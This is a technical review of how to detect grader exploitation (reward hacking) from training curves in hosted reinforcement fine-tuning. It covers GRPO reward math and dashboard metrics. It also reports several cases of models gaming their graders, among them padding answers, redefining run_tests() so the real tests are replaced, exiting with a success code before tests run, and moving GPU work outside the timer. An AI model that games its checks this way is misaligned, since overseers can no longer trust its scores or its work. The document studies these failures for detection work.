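# Detecting Grader Exploitation from Training Curves in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning

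## How reinforcement fine-tuning is scored and what its dashboards show

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) adapts a language model to a task by scoring its answers. The model answers each training prompt several times, a grader gives each answer a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a few lines of code or a second language model with marking instructions. Its final output, usually between 0 and 1, is the reward that training maximises. AI companies and cloud providers sell RFT as a hosted service. The customer uploads prompts and a grader, the provider runs the training, and a dashboard plots the reward as the job runs.

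A rising curve means that the model's answers are scoring better with this particular grader. Often the answers are getting better, but graders have flaws, and training also reinforces answers that exploit them. As Lee explained in *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Finetuning* (2025), Microsoft's customers could at first evaluate an RFT model only after the run had finished, so a badly chosen or exploited grader could waste a lot of time and money. Customers can see the training curves while there is still time to stop the job, at no extra cost.

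### One training step

*Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide to its service, uses the example of a fictional firm that wants a model to answer security questionnaires from its policy document. One prompt is a question about whether the firm has a dedicated security team. The model has to return a label (`yes`, `no` or `needs review`) and a short explanation. A string check scores the label 1 if it equals the reference label and 0 otherwise. A second model, GPT-4o, scores the explanation from 0 to 1 against the policy and a reference answer. The reward is the average of the two scores. A grader that combines several sub-scores by a formula, as this one does, is called a multi-grader.

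Each step begins with a batch of such prompts. The model samples several answers to every prompt, and the answers to one prompt form a small group. AWS's *RFT*, a reference page for Amazon's SageMaker service, lists an allowed range of 1 to 32 answers per prompt. Fireworks AI, which hosts training for open models, suggests 4 or 8 and warns that fewer than 4 may hurt the result.

Suppose the model gives four answers to the question about the security team. The first has the right label and an accurate explanation, and earns 1. The second has the right label and a worthless explanation, the third a good explanation under the wrong label, and each earns 0.5. The fourth fails on both counts and earns 0. The algorithm now has to turn these rewards into a direction of change. The standard open method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced in 2024.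 It compares each answer with the rest of its group:

`A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)`

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group, and A_i is the answer's advantage. In the example the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. A policy-gradient update makes the tokens of the first answer more probable and those of the fourth less probable, in proportion to the advantage, while the two middle answers contribute nothing. SageMaker's settings also include a clipping limit on how far one update can move the model and an optional penalty for drifting from its starting point.

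The formula scores each answer only relative to the others in its group. If all four answers earn the same reward, high or low, every difference from the mean is zero and the group, called a zero-variance group, gives no learning signal. This is presumably why OpenAI advises against RFT when a model already scores at the very bottom or the very top of the scale. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the overall scale of the differences, so rewards of 0.96, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.94 yield the same advantages as 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Once the answers to a prompt are otherwise equal, a grader quirk worth one hundredth of a point can therefore push the model as hard as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one did earlier.

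It is unclear how far this applies to OpenAI's service. OpenAI says only that it applies "policy-gradient updates" based on the rewards, and gives no formula for the advantage. The service samples several answers to each prompt, so it probably compares them in some way, but the exact arithmetic above comes from GRPO.

According to OpenAI's *Graders*, a Python grader that crashes or returns an invalid number scores the answer 0, and so does a model grader whose output is not numeric. Answers that the grader cannot process therefore lower the average reward just as wrong answers do. As a result, a reward curve can rise a good deal when the model merely learns the required output format, even if the substance of its answers has not changed.

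### Exploitation, overfitting and broken graders

Grader exploitation means raising the reward through a flaw in the grader without improving at the intended task. Most researchers call it reward hacking, and OpenAI also uses the term "grader hacking". The definition depends on the task the customer had in mind, which is separate from the grader. Benign learning, in which the reward rises because the model does that task better, can produce exactly the same reward curve, because the chart plots only the grader's scores.

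In the security questionnaire example, the label check requires an exact match. OpenAI also provides a looser operation, `like`, which returns 1 whenever the answer contains the reference text. A customer might choose it to allow for stray punctuation, but the label "yes, no, needs review" would then get full marks on every question because it contains every possible answer. A model that found this string would receive the full half of the reward assigned to the label without answering the question.

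Overfitting differs from grader exploitation because it can happen even when the grader is faultless. An overfitted model has learned particulars of the training prompts, such as memorised answers, and does worse on prompts it has not seen. A faulty grader is exploitable only if it scores some answers higher than others, partly for the wrong reasons. If a customer's grader checks for a field that the model never outputs, every answer scores 0 and training has nothing to reinforce. Fireworks AI automatically stops a job when every answer in a full pass through the data has received the same score, and tells the customer to check the grader.

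Skewed data is a borderline case of grader exploitation. OpenAI warns that when one label dominates a dataset, the model may learn to guess that label. If most labels were `yes`, always answering `yes` would raise the reward without making the model better at reading the policy. The fault is more in the data than in the grader, but the resulting model is just as useless to the customer.

Hosted services usually ask for a second set of prompts for validation, on which the model does not train. The validation reward can expose overfitting, but not an exploit of the grader, because the same grader scores both sets of answers. OpenAI, for example, computes the average training and validation rewards with the graders in the job's configuration. An exploit such as the label "yes, no, needs review" works as well on an unseen question as on a familiar one, so both curves rise together.

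Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* says that a significant divergence between training and validation reward may be a sign of reward hacking. This is right for exploits tied to particular training items, such as a mistaken reference answer that the model has learned to reproduce. But an exploit that works on any prompt inflates both rewards, so the curves agree and the exploit goes unnoticed. Fireworks AI and Amazon interpret a large gap between the two rewards as overfitting, which seems the likelier explanation in most cases.

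The shared grader also affects which checkpoints (saved copies of the model) OpenAI keeps. OpenAI creates one at each validation step but keeps only the three with the highest validation reward. If the model starts exploiting the grader halfway through the run and this raises its validation reward, all three will probably come from after that point. A customer who wants an earlier copy has to pause the job before then, which produces a separate snapshot.

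Determining whether a model has exploited its grader requires a measure of task quality that does not share the grader's flaws. OpenAI suggests ratings by human experts. A model that has exploited its grader will score well with the grader and badly with the experts.

### Four signatures

Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so it is tempting to look for exploitation in the curves themselves. A signature, in this sense, is a pattern in the training metrics that people take as a sign of it. A sudden jump in reward may mark the step at which the model found an exploit and training began to spread it. Reward that settles near the grader's maximum may mean that the model has found answers the grader cannot fault, which is odd on a task where a competent human would lose marks. Shrinking variance across the samples for a prompt may come from a model that repeats one winning formula. In a weighted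 multi-grader, sub-scores that move apart may show the model collecting the easy points and neglecting the rest. Ordinary fast learning can produce every one of these patterns too. (Growth in output length is another well-known sign, with problems of its own.)

The providers' guidance seldom links these patterns to exploitation. Fireworks AI attributes spikes in the reward curve to noisy rewards or outliers, and a plateau to possible convergence. It mentions exploits mainly when the reward climbs, crashes and stays low, for which it also lists an excessive learning rate and the loss of earlier abilities as possible causes. AWS's *Monitoring RFT training*, which covers SageMaker, lists a plateau both as a symptom of poor learning and as a reason to stop. It warns about variance only when it grows, as a sign of instability, so a customer who followed that advice alone would watch for the opposite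 of the third signature.

### What the dashboards report

OpenAI publishes a record of metrics for each training step, and its guide shows one from step 10 of a real 20-step job. The main metrics are `train_reward_mean`, which was 0.42 at that step, and `valid_reward_mean`, which was 0.675. Each component of a multi-grader has its own training and validation means. The record also includes counts of grader errors by type, such as answers the grader could not parse, as well as timings and the average number of reasoning tokens the model produces while working towards an answer.

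Changes in either reward average are hard to interpret from step to step. The training mean covers different prompts at each step, and OpenAI cautions that its values are not directly comparable. The validation prompts stay the same, but there may be few of them. In the example, dividing the token totals by the token averages gives 501 graded training answers and 20 validation answers. For 20 independent scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.675, the standard error can be as large as 0.1, so a rise of that size between two validation runs could be due to chance.

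The record gives every reward only as a mean, which matters more for the signatures. It omits within-group variance (how much the rewards for answers to one prompt differ), the share of zero-variance groups, and the share of answers with the maximum reward. It also omits policy entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens and falls as output becomes more predictable. A customer can see from the per-grader means whether sub-scores diverge on average, but not whether the answers that gain on one component are the same ones that lose on another.

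A mean can hide a great deal about variance. Take a grader that gives only 0 or 1, and an average reward of 0.5. Perhaps the model gets half of its answers right on every prompt. Or perhaps it gets all of them right on half the prompts and all of them wrong on the other half. Under GRPO every group carries a learning signal in the first case and no group does in the second, yet the dashboard shows the same 0.5. Pooling all the answers and reporting their spread would not help, because for groups of equal size

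`total variance = average within-group variance + variance of the group means`

and the total is 0.25 in both cases. In the first case all of it lies within the groups, in the second all of it lies between them. This limits the value of SageMaker's reward distribution, which AWS describes as the percentage of responses with high, medium and low rewards. The distribution does help with the second signature, since it would show answers piling up at the top of the scale.

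Amazon's other service, Bedrock, has different charts. AWS's *Monitor your RFT training job* (2026), a draft for its European cloud, lists training loss, reward statistics, accuracy on training and validation data, and a "reward margin", the difference between the rewards of good and bad responses. The margin might approximate a within-group measure, but AWS does not define which responses it compares. Microsoft documents the same two reward means for its Foundry platform as OpenAI does, along with reasoning tokens and an automatic evaluation at regular intervals during the job.

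| Service | Reward averages | Spread of rewards | Sub-scores | Individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training and validation | None | Mean per grader | In a linked evaluation, one run per validation step |
| Microsoft (Foundry) | Training and validation | None | No separate curve documented | Prompts, answers and grades at each checkpoint |
| AWS (SageMaker) | Training; validation needs a separate job | Share of high, medium and low rewards | None documented | Manual review after training |
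| AWS (Bedrock) | "Reward statistics", plus accuracy on both sets | Reward margin | None documented | None documented |
| Fireworks AI | Training and evaluation | Computable from exported data | None documented | Every answer with its score |

AWS tells SageMaker customers to compare training and validation rewards to detect overfitting, but it also says on the same page, which was written for a beta version, that the service does not support validation data during training.

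Fireworks comes closest to providing the data that the third signature requires. Its dashboard lists each answer with its score and the identifier of its dataset row, and customers can export this data, group the scores by row at each step and compute the within-group variance. Getting the same figure on OpenAI's platform takes more work. OpenAI's interface for running a grader on a single sample returns the reward and sub-rewards, so a customer could draw, say, eight answers per prompt from a saved checkpoint, grade them and compute the variance. This gives a value only for each surviving checkpoint, not for the steps in between. None of the monitoring guides lists policy entropy, which cannot be computed from scores alone.

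OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform. It closed the platform to new customers in May 2026, will accept no new jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027, and set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for the evaluation product that displayed individual answers. OpenAI's *Deprecations* also lists a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for o4-mini, the only model its RFT guide supports. Microsoft has been offering RFT on o4-mini and, by invitation, on GPT-5. OpenAI had said it intended to make grader hacking easier to detect during training, but that now looks unlikely on OpenAI's fine-tuning platform.

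The newer products let customers write the training loop themselves. Brady (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, announced a public preview of one, Programmed Training, for which Microsoft runs the processors. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes a similar arrangement for open models. Customers who write the loop have access to every reward at every step, and can log within-group variance with a line or two of code.

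## The reward curve of a model that is learning the task

To judge whether a reward curve is suspicious, one has to know what the curve looks like when a model is learning the task. The simplest case has one prompt, a grader that gives either 0 or 1, and a model that produces a rewarded answer with probability p. The average reward on the prompt is then p, so the reward curve shows how p changes over time.

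### One prompt and a binary grader

Let z be the log-odds of a rewarded answer, so that `p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))`. Training adjusts z, and p moves with it. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. This factor peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and almost vanishes when p is close to 0 or 1, and it enters the calculation twice. Policy gradient moves z in proportion to the slope of the average reward, which is p(1 − p), and the change in z then passes into p through the same factor. If the time unit absorbs the learning rate, the result is

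`dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]^2`

The model learns slowly when its reward is near the bottom of the scale, because it rarely produces an answer worth reinforcing, and near the top, because it rarely produces one worth discouraging.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1 that is √(p(1 − p)), which is why *Goldilocks RL* (2026) writes the advantage of an answer with reward r as `(r − p)/√(p(1 − p))`. Dividing the push on z by the same quantity gives

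`dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)`

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this normalised law from a model in which each way of answering is one arm of a slot machine. Both equations have exact solutions. The time p takes to move from one value to another is the change in `2 ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p) − 1/p` under the plain law, and in `2(2p − 1)/√(p(1 − p))` under the normalised one.

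| Change in p | Time, plain law | Time, normalised law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 | 43 |
| 1% to 10% | 95 | 14 |
| 10% to 90% | 27 | 11 |
| 90% to 99% | 95 | 14 |

Under the plain law, a model that starts at 1% takes 95 time units to reach 10% and another 27 to reach 90%. Under the normalised law, the two stages are closer in length, at 14 and 11 units, but the curve has the same S-shape. A reward curve can therefore start slowly, rise steeply and level off without any exploit. The time units depend on the learning rate, so only the ratios between these times are informative about a real job.

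The same task and grader can give quite different-looking curves with two base models that start at different values of p. A model that begins at 50% has no slow start, because its curve is steepest on the first step. One that begins at 0.1% may appear to learn nothing for most of the run. Rad and colleagues point out that if p is exactly zero, it stays there, because training has nothing to reinforce.

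The normalised law also overstates the speed of the early phase, because it assumes groups large enough to measure p exactly. With 8 answers per group and p at 1%, about 92% of groups contain no rewarded answer and so produce no update. Averaged over all groups, the update to z is roughly a quarter of what the law gives. The climb from 1% to 10% then takes somewhat under 40 time units instead of 14, while the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 13, so small groups make the curve's S shape more pronounced.

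### The same curve for a skill and for an exploit

The only fact the derivation uses about the rewarded answer is that the grader gives it a 1. Under the loose label check from the security questionnaire, a model that starts by answering "yes, no, needs review" 1% of the time follows the same path to 10% and 90% as one that starts by reading the policy document correctly 1% of the time. With a single binary grader, the shape of the mean reward curve therefore can't show whether a model is exploiting the grader or learning the task.

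Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a much stronger version of this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the research name for training against an automatic check.) They split the answers that the grader accepts into correct answers and hacks, and note that the expected reward depends only on the combined rate of the two. Suppose the reward rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while hacks go from 10% to 40% of accepted answers. The rate of correct answers then falls from 0.54 to 0.48, even though the reward curve looks healthy. In their experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell.

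Moya and colleagues' proof covers far more than the reward curve. Their monitor sees every prompt, answer, and grade, as well as the model's parameters and gradients, and they show that this record has the same probability distribution whether or not some accepted answers are hacks. Training uses only an answer's grade, not its true correctness, so changing which accepted answers count as correct changes nothing in the record. The proof assumes a fixed grader that never rejects a correct answer. It also assumes that the monitor has no other source of information, so it does not apply to a person who knows the task and reads the answers.

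A model can often earn reward on the same prompt either by answering correctly or by using an exploit. Rad and colleagues find that when several ways of answering earn the same reward, the one that was most likely at the start eventually dominates. Suppose the exploit starts at 2% and the correct answer at 1%, with the remaining probability spread thinly over many different wrong answers. In their model, when the total reward reaches 10%, the exploit accounts for about 8.5 percentage points and the correct answer for 1.5. At 50%, the exploit accounts for about 49 points and the correct answer for 1, yet the total reward still follows a smooth S-curve. In a real network the two behaviours share parameters, so the outcome will be less clear-cut, but the example suggests that sampling the untrained model for exploits is worthwhile.

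If a grader makes mistakes at random, passing 10% of wrong answers and failing 10% of right ones, the reward starts near 0.1 and levels off near 0.9. According to Rad and colleagues, training still converges on right answers, though more slowly, as long as the grader passes right answers more often than wrong ones. When they added artificial errors to the grading of Python tasks for a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose when this condition held and fell when it was reversed. Random errors do limited harm because they affect all wrong answers equally, so training doesn't favor any particular one. An exploit, by contrast, is an error that one kind of answer reliably triggers, and in the equations it behaves like another rewarded answer.

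### Averaging over many prompts

A dashboard plots the average over many prompts, and an average of S-curves need not be an S-curve. Take a dataset with equal numbers of easy, hard and very hard prompts, on which the model starts with success rates of 30%, 1% and 0.1%. If each prompt follows the normalised law independently, the success rates develop as follows:

| Prompts | t = 0 | t = 10 | t = 30 | t = 50 | t = 80 |
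|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 95% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Hard | 1% | 4% | 97% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Very hard | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 99% |
| Average | 10% | 33% | 65% | 67% | 99% |

The average reward hardly moves between t = 30 and t = 50, and a customer might well conclude that training had finished, but it then rises by another third. The grader in this example is perfect, and the model improves throughout. If the difficulties were spread evenly between the extremes, the curve would rise steadily instead of in steps.

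The calculation leaves out transfer from easy prompts to hard ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies this transfer mathematically, using a small transformer that learns to chain L operations and earns a reward only if the final result is right. The model's success rate is roughly the reliability of a single operation raised to the power L. For a chain of 20 operations, a reliability of 80% gives a success rate of about 1%, 90% gives 12%, and 99% gives 82%. The model can practise the single operation on short chains while its score on long chains stays near zero, and its score on long chains then rises quickly.

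The shape of the average reward curve depends on the gaps between difficulty levels. Huang and colleagues prove that when each level is only moderately longer than the one before, progress on one level starts to help the next before the first has saturated, so the plateaus are short. When the gaps are large, the model has to become almost perfect at one level before the next yields any visible reward, which produces a long plateau and then a rapid rise. They also saw both patterns when they trained models on multiplication problems with mixed numbers of digits. Training on a full range of digit lengths gave steady progress, but with a few widely spaced lengths, reward on the harder problems stayed flat for long periods, sometimes permanently.

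The theory assumes an idealised task and a mostly frozen network, so its formulas for plateau length will not apply to a customer's job. The pattern does occur in practice, though. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report a model that stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before it climbed to nearly 100%. *Ray Interference* (2019) had already analysed such plateaus outside language models, in small bandit problems where a policy learning two things at once can almost stop improving before it speeds up again.

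*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) sorts training examples into easy ones that saturate early, hard ones on which the model improves smoothly, and a third group on which it keeps earning some reward throughout training but doesn't improve. The equations above don't allow for this third group, because in them any prompt with some success eventually reaches 100%. In a real dataset, such prompts would keep the average reward below the maximum, so the height of the plateau would depend on the mix of prompts as much as on the quality of the grader.

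### Laws fitted to real runs

Several groups have fitted formulas to measured curves. The largest effort is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mainly on training an 8-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems. Every 100 steps they measured its pass rate R on 1,000 held-out prompts. They fitted

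`R − R_0 = (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)`

where C is the compute spent so far, R_0 the initial pass rate, A the final one, C_mid the compute at which half the gain has arrived, and B the steepness. This is an S-curve when the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of compute. For stable training methods, curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours predicted the next 8,000 closely.

B was about 1.8 to 2 in their comparisons. With B equal to 2, the remaining shortfall shrinks as 1/C² late in the run, which matches the 1/t² of the normalised law. The match may be a coincidence, since an average over a thousand prompts need not follow the law for one prompt. Their results also give a reason not to take the single-prompt times literally. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all gave similar performance, although the simple equations predict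 large differences in speed. They left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because this made the fits more stable, so their work provides little evidence about slow starts.

A formula can fit a reward curve well without identifying the process that produced it. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, once on maths alone and once on maths and code. They fitted both Khatri and colleagues' S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute. Within the 200 steps, the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable, with an average R² (the share of the variation in the data that a fit accounts for) above 0.99. When training continued to step 350, the maths run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off much as the S-curve had predicted. Cheng and colleagues derive both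 formulas as local approximations to a single process, in which the model shifts probability between strategies it already has. A customer therefore cannot reliably tell from the early part of a curve where it will level off.

These curves plot held-out scores against compute, whereas a hosted dashboard plots training reward against steps. In *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models*, Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) give an early formula for training reward against steps. They found that the remaining gap to the highest observed reward shrinks in proportion to the step number raised to the power −0.3. Half of the gain therefore arrives by step 10 and three quarters by step 100. This curve is steepest at the start, so it cannot describe a run that improves slowly at first.

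Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, propose a formula that can. They treat the gap between the current and the final reward like the displacement of a damped spring. Momentum, the part of each update that the optimiser carries over into the next, plays the role of mass, and so does the delay that arises when the model trains on answers sampled from a slightly older version of itself. If the damping is just strong enough to prevent overshoot, the reward follows

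`R(t) = R_inf − (R_inf − R_0)(1 + ωt)e^(−ωt)`

R_0 is the initial reward, R_inf is the plateau, and ω sets how fast the reward rises. The curve starts flat and is steepest at t = 1/ω, when the reward has made 26% of its total gain. It reaches 90% of the gain by about t = 3.9/ω. Ghosh and colleagues call this a three-phase law, after its slow start, rapid rise and plateau.

They tested the law on three open models of 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The task was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and the grader gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They trained each model with groups of 4 and groups of 16 answers, using two random seeds per configuration. The law's fit to the average of the two seeds had an R² of at least 0.91 on training reward in all six configurations, and 0.97 in the best. Larger groups barely changed the average curve and reduced the scatter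 between runs, as the theory predicts.

The theory assumes that the expected reward alone describes the state of the whole model. Ghosh and colleagues say that this holds exactly for a simple table of answer probabilities and only approximately for a deep network. They also linearise the equation around the plateau, so it describes the approach to the plateau better than the start of the run. They rely on earlier work for the existence of a stable plateau. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) proved under mild assumptions that GRPO's success rate converges to a value above that of the starting model. R_0, R_inf and ω come from fitting the curve, not from theory.

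Their explanation of the slow start, inertia, is doubtful. With the common momentum setting of 0.9 and freshly sampled answers, the ratio of mass to damping in their equations is about ten steps, so inertia could slow the rise in reward for only about that long. They also place all their GSM8K runs deep in the regime where inertia dies out almost at once. A longer slow start more likely comes from rare rewards, as in the single-prompt equations, or from a required format that the model had not yet learned.

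The test was also small, with one dataset and two seeds, and it trained only small add-on matrices (LoRA) instead of all the weights. A formula with three free parameters can fit most smooth S-shaped curves, so the high R² is better evidence for the general shape than for this particular equation. It is even less useful for detecting exploitation. Ghosh and colleagues suspect reward hacking in two of the six configurations, because evaluation reward lagged behind training reward, yet the training curves of those two also fit the law with an R² of at least 0.91.

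## Sudden jumps in reward

Average reward jumps when the model changes its behaviour on many prompts within a few steps. Exploits can easily cause this because they often work regardless of the prompt. The label "yes, no, needs review" earns full marks on every question in the security questionnaire, whereas learning the policy's encryption rules barely helps the model answer a question about staff vetting.

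### Why an exploit can spread quickly

Suppose a dataset has 100 prompts, and each training step samples eight answers to each of 32 prompts, 256 in all. Suppose also that an exploit that works on every prompt appears in 0.1% of the untrained model's answers. The chance that a step contains at least one such answer is about 23%, so the first should appear within four or five steps. Suppose instead that each prompt has its own correct answer, which the model also produces 0.1% of the time. Successes are just as frequent over the whole dataset, but each one helps with only one prompt. A given prompt comes up about every third step, so its first success takes about 390 steps on average.

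Reinforcement widens the gap because each update averages over the prompts in the batch. If the same exploit earns reward on all of them, their contributions point the same way and add up. An answer that suits only one prompt is reinforced only when that prompt is in the batch, and that prompt contributes just 1/32 of the update. Over the whole run, the shared behaviour is reinforced about 100 times as much, a factor equal to the number of prompts in the dataset. Most real skills fall somewhere in between, since learning to answer one question usually helps with similar ones.

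GRPO also gives successful answers the largest advantage on prompts where the model mostly fails. If one answer in a group of eight earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, its advantage is √7, or about 2.6. If half the group earns 1, each of those answers has an advantage of only 1. *Kevin* (2025) trained models to write fast programs for graphics processors. The tasks were too hard for its 7-billion-parameter model, so the only answers that earned any reward were often copies of the reference code the model was meant to replace, and GRPO's normalisation reinforced these copies disproportionately. The project moved to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, which still found a subtler exploit, rewriting the simple operations and leaving the computationally heavy ones unchanged. If this explanation is right, an exploit should raise reward most on hard prompts.

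*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) compared models of increasing size trained on flawed rewards. The flawed reward rose with size, but the true reward sometimes dropped sharply from one size to the next, a change called a phase transition in the paper. These drops are differences between finished models, so they are not evidence that the reward curve of a single run will jump.

### Documented cases

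OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a jump in reward during training on OpenAI's hosted service. The model had to read a short patient case and answer a question about it with exactly one phrase, such as a diagnosis or a treatment. OpenAI drew 100 training cases and 100 test cases from a public dataset and trained its o4-mini reasoning model. Reward stagnated with the first grader, which compared the answer with the reference word by word and gave 85% of the reward for a fuzzy match and 15% for an exact one.

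OpenAI then had another model, GPT-4.1, grade the answers by a rubric. An exact match was worth 0.15, a clinical synonym 0.35, a term from the same disease family 0.35 and a partial overlap of words 0.15, and the grader added up whatever applied. Scores soon jumped, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points, because the model being trained had begun to pad its single phrase with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans, not because its answers were clinically more accurate. When the reference answer was aspirin, for example, it gave chewable aspirin with a dose and added nitroglycerin. A longer answer was more likely to satisfy several criteria at once, and the rubric had no penalty for extra text. Because all the criteria fed into one score, the dashboard could not show which had risen.

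The revised grader put 90% of the weight on clinical similarity, judged on a six-level scale, and 10% on similarity of wording. OpenAI used the padded answers from the exploited run to design and check this grader. After training with it, the model averaged 0.72 on the test cases over three runs, against 0.67 for the untrained o4-mini. The earlier jump was four to six times as large as this gain of about 5 points. Some of the gain may not reflect medical skill, because the grader used in training also produced these scores, scores on the old string grader hardly improved, and OpenAI noticed that some wordiness had returned.

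The string grader had a similar loophole. Its fuzzy comparison gives full marks to any answer that contains every word of the reference, so a padded answer could earn 0.85. Yet the reward in that run never rose suddenly, so a loophole does not guarantee a jump.

In the conference talk *How to Train Your Agent*, Corbitt (2025) described two jumps in reward at OpenPipe, which trains models with reinforcement learning. In the first, an engineer was training a model on Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which the player sorts 16 words into four groups of four. The reward barely moved until about step 40, then rose sharply. The engineer announced that the model had solved the game, but it was putting every word in every group. This got a perfect score because the grading code didn't check that each group had only four words.

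The second model wrote headlines for Hacker News, a site where readers vote on links. Its grader was a reward model trained on past articles and their votes. The reward climbed for about the first thousand steps, and Corbitt thought the headlines were getting better. Around step 1,200 the reward jumped because the model had started giving every article the same title, "Google lays off 80% of workforce", regardless of its content. OpenPipe fixed the problem by adding a second grader that checked whether the article supported the title. A model can therefore start exploiting its grader even after a long period of real improvement.

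The most detailed measurements come from coding tasks with a deliberate loophole. *Steering RL Training*, a study posted on LessWrong, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The prompt said that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, but if the model defined its own function with that name, its version replaced the real tests. Before training, the model exploited this loophole or tried to in only 0.09% of its answers, or about one every four or five steps at 256 answers per step. In every run with the loophole and no countermeasures, exploits outnumbered correct answers within about 80 to 100 steps.

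On evaluation problems, the trained models used the loophole 79% of the time, even though the study varied the function's name. In another 14% of cases, they solved the problem correctly but replaced the tests anyway. These answers would have earned the reward without replacing the tests, so the rise in reward understates how often the models did so. Models trained without the loophole exploited it roughly 0% of the time.

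In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs on LeetCode tasks with two such loopholes, under 33 combinations of settings. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the grader. A model that used the exploit more often before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner. Sampling the untrained model can therefore reveal that an exploit exists, but not when onset will occur. Onset depended on the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of answers per prompt. More answers per prompt led to earlier onset, and presenting easy prompts before hard ones made exploitation worse.

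Onset varied a good deal even between runs with identical settings. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the median onset of five others with the same settings, the prediction was off by 24% on average, so a customer who reruns a suspicious job learns little from seeing the jump at a different step. Deng and colleagues also built a simulator in which each prompt has its own probabilities of getting a correct answer, an exploiting answer or some other answer, and the outcome on one prompt can change behaviour on the rest. Fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, the simulator predicted median onset to within 11%, which gives some support to the idea that exploits spread from prompt to prompt.

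In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* described exploitation in the coding environments the company uses to train its own models. Its main finding was that models that learned to exploit these environments then also misbehaved on unrelated tests. The models had learned about the exploits beforehand, either from the prompt or from extra training documents. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. One of the exploits was to end the program with a success code before any test could run.

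When the prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them, all four models learned them under most settings, though in one run the model later stopped using them. When information about the exploits came only from documents, two of the four learned to exploit the tests. Golechha and colleagues found that exploitation became more consistent after they switched to harder problems, which fits the explanation in *Kevin*. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, by contrast, reports that 8- and 14-billion-parameter models from the same family as Qwen3-4B learned exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for some. EleutherAI tried many variations of the training method.

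*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used sudden jumps in reward to trigger checks for exploits. It trained a model to speed up 250 GPU programs and rewarded it in proportion to the speedup. The timer measured only the main queue of operations, and 82 of the 250 programs moved work to other queues, where it was not timed. This produced an apparent 18-fold speedup overall. The team corrected the timer and added a second model that examines the code whenever the reward jumps, using the three most similar cases from a database of known exploits.

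The size of a jump does not reliably indicate whether the improvement is real. In one task, Li and colleagues' model replaced a full matrix multiplication with a calculation that gives the same result but requires much less computation, a genuine 64-fold speedup. Their alarm also relies on the rewards of individual answers. On a dashboard that plots only the mean of 256 answers, one answer going from 0 to 1 moves the curve by about 0.004.

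### Jumps with benign causes

Exploits spread fast because the same exploit works on many prompts, and some legitimate behaviour spreads fast for the same reason. The most common example is using the correct output format, which every prompt requires. Golechha and colleagues gave 1 point for putting the required tags around the model's reasoning and, only if the tags were right, another 4 points for passing the tests. Suppose a model solves 30% of problems and gets the tags right half the time. Its average is 1.1 points out of 5. Once it always gets the tags right, its average doubles to 2.2, although it is no better at programming.

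A possible real case is the training curve Corbitt showed for an agent that answers questions about a user's email. The agent's accuracy rose sharply at the start, then climbed gradually to 96%, compared with 90% for OpenAI's o3 model. Corbitt guessed that the early rise came from learning to call the search tools correctly. If a service reports parsing errors, a customer can check such a guess, since the error count should fall as the reward rises when the format is responsible.

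A model can also learn a real skill suddenly. Sun and colleagues saw the long plateau and sudden climb they reported when they trained a model on a family of puzzles in a programming language they had invented. Before this training, the model had failed these puzzles even with 128 attempts at each. In a second experiment, the model had to write programs that simulate bouncing balls and predict a ball's position exactly. It trained on 6,000 basic problems of six kinds. The reward stayed near zero until about step 200 and then jumped to 0.7.

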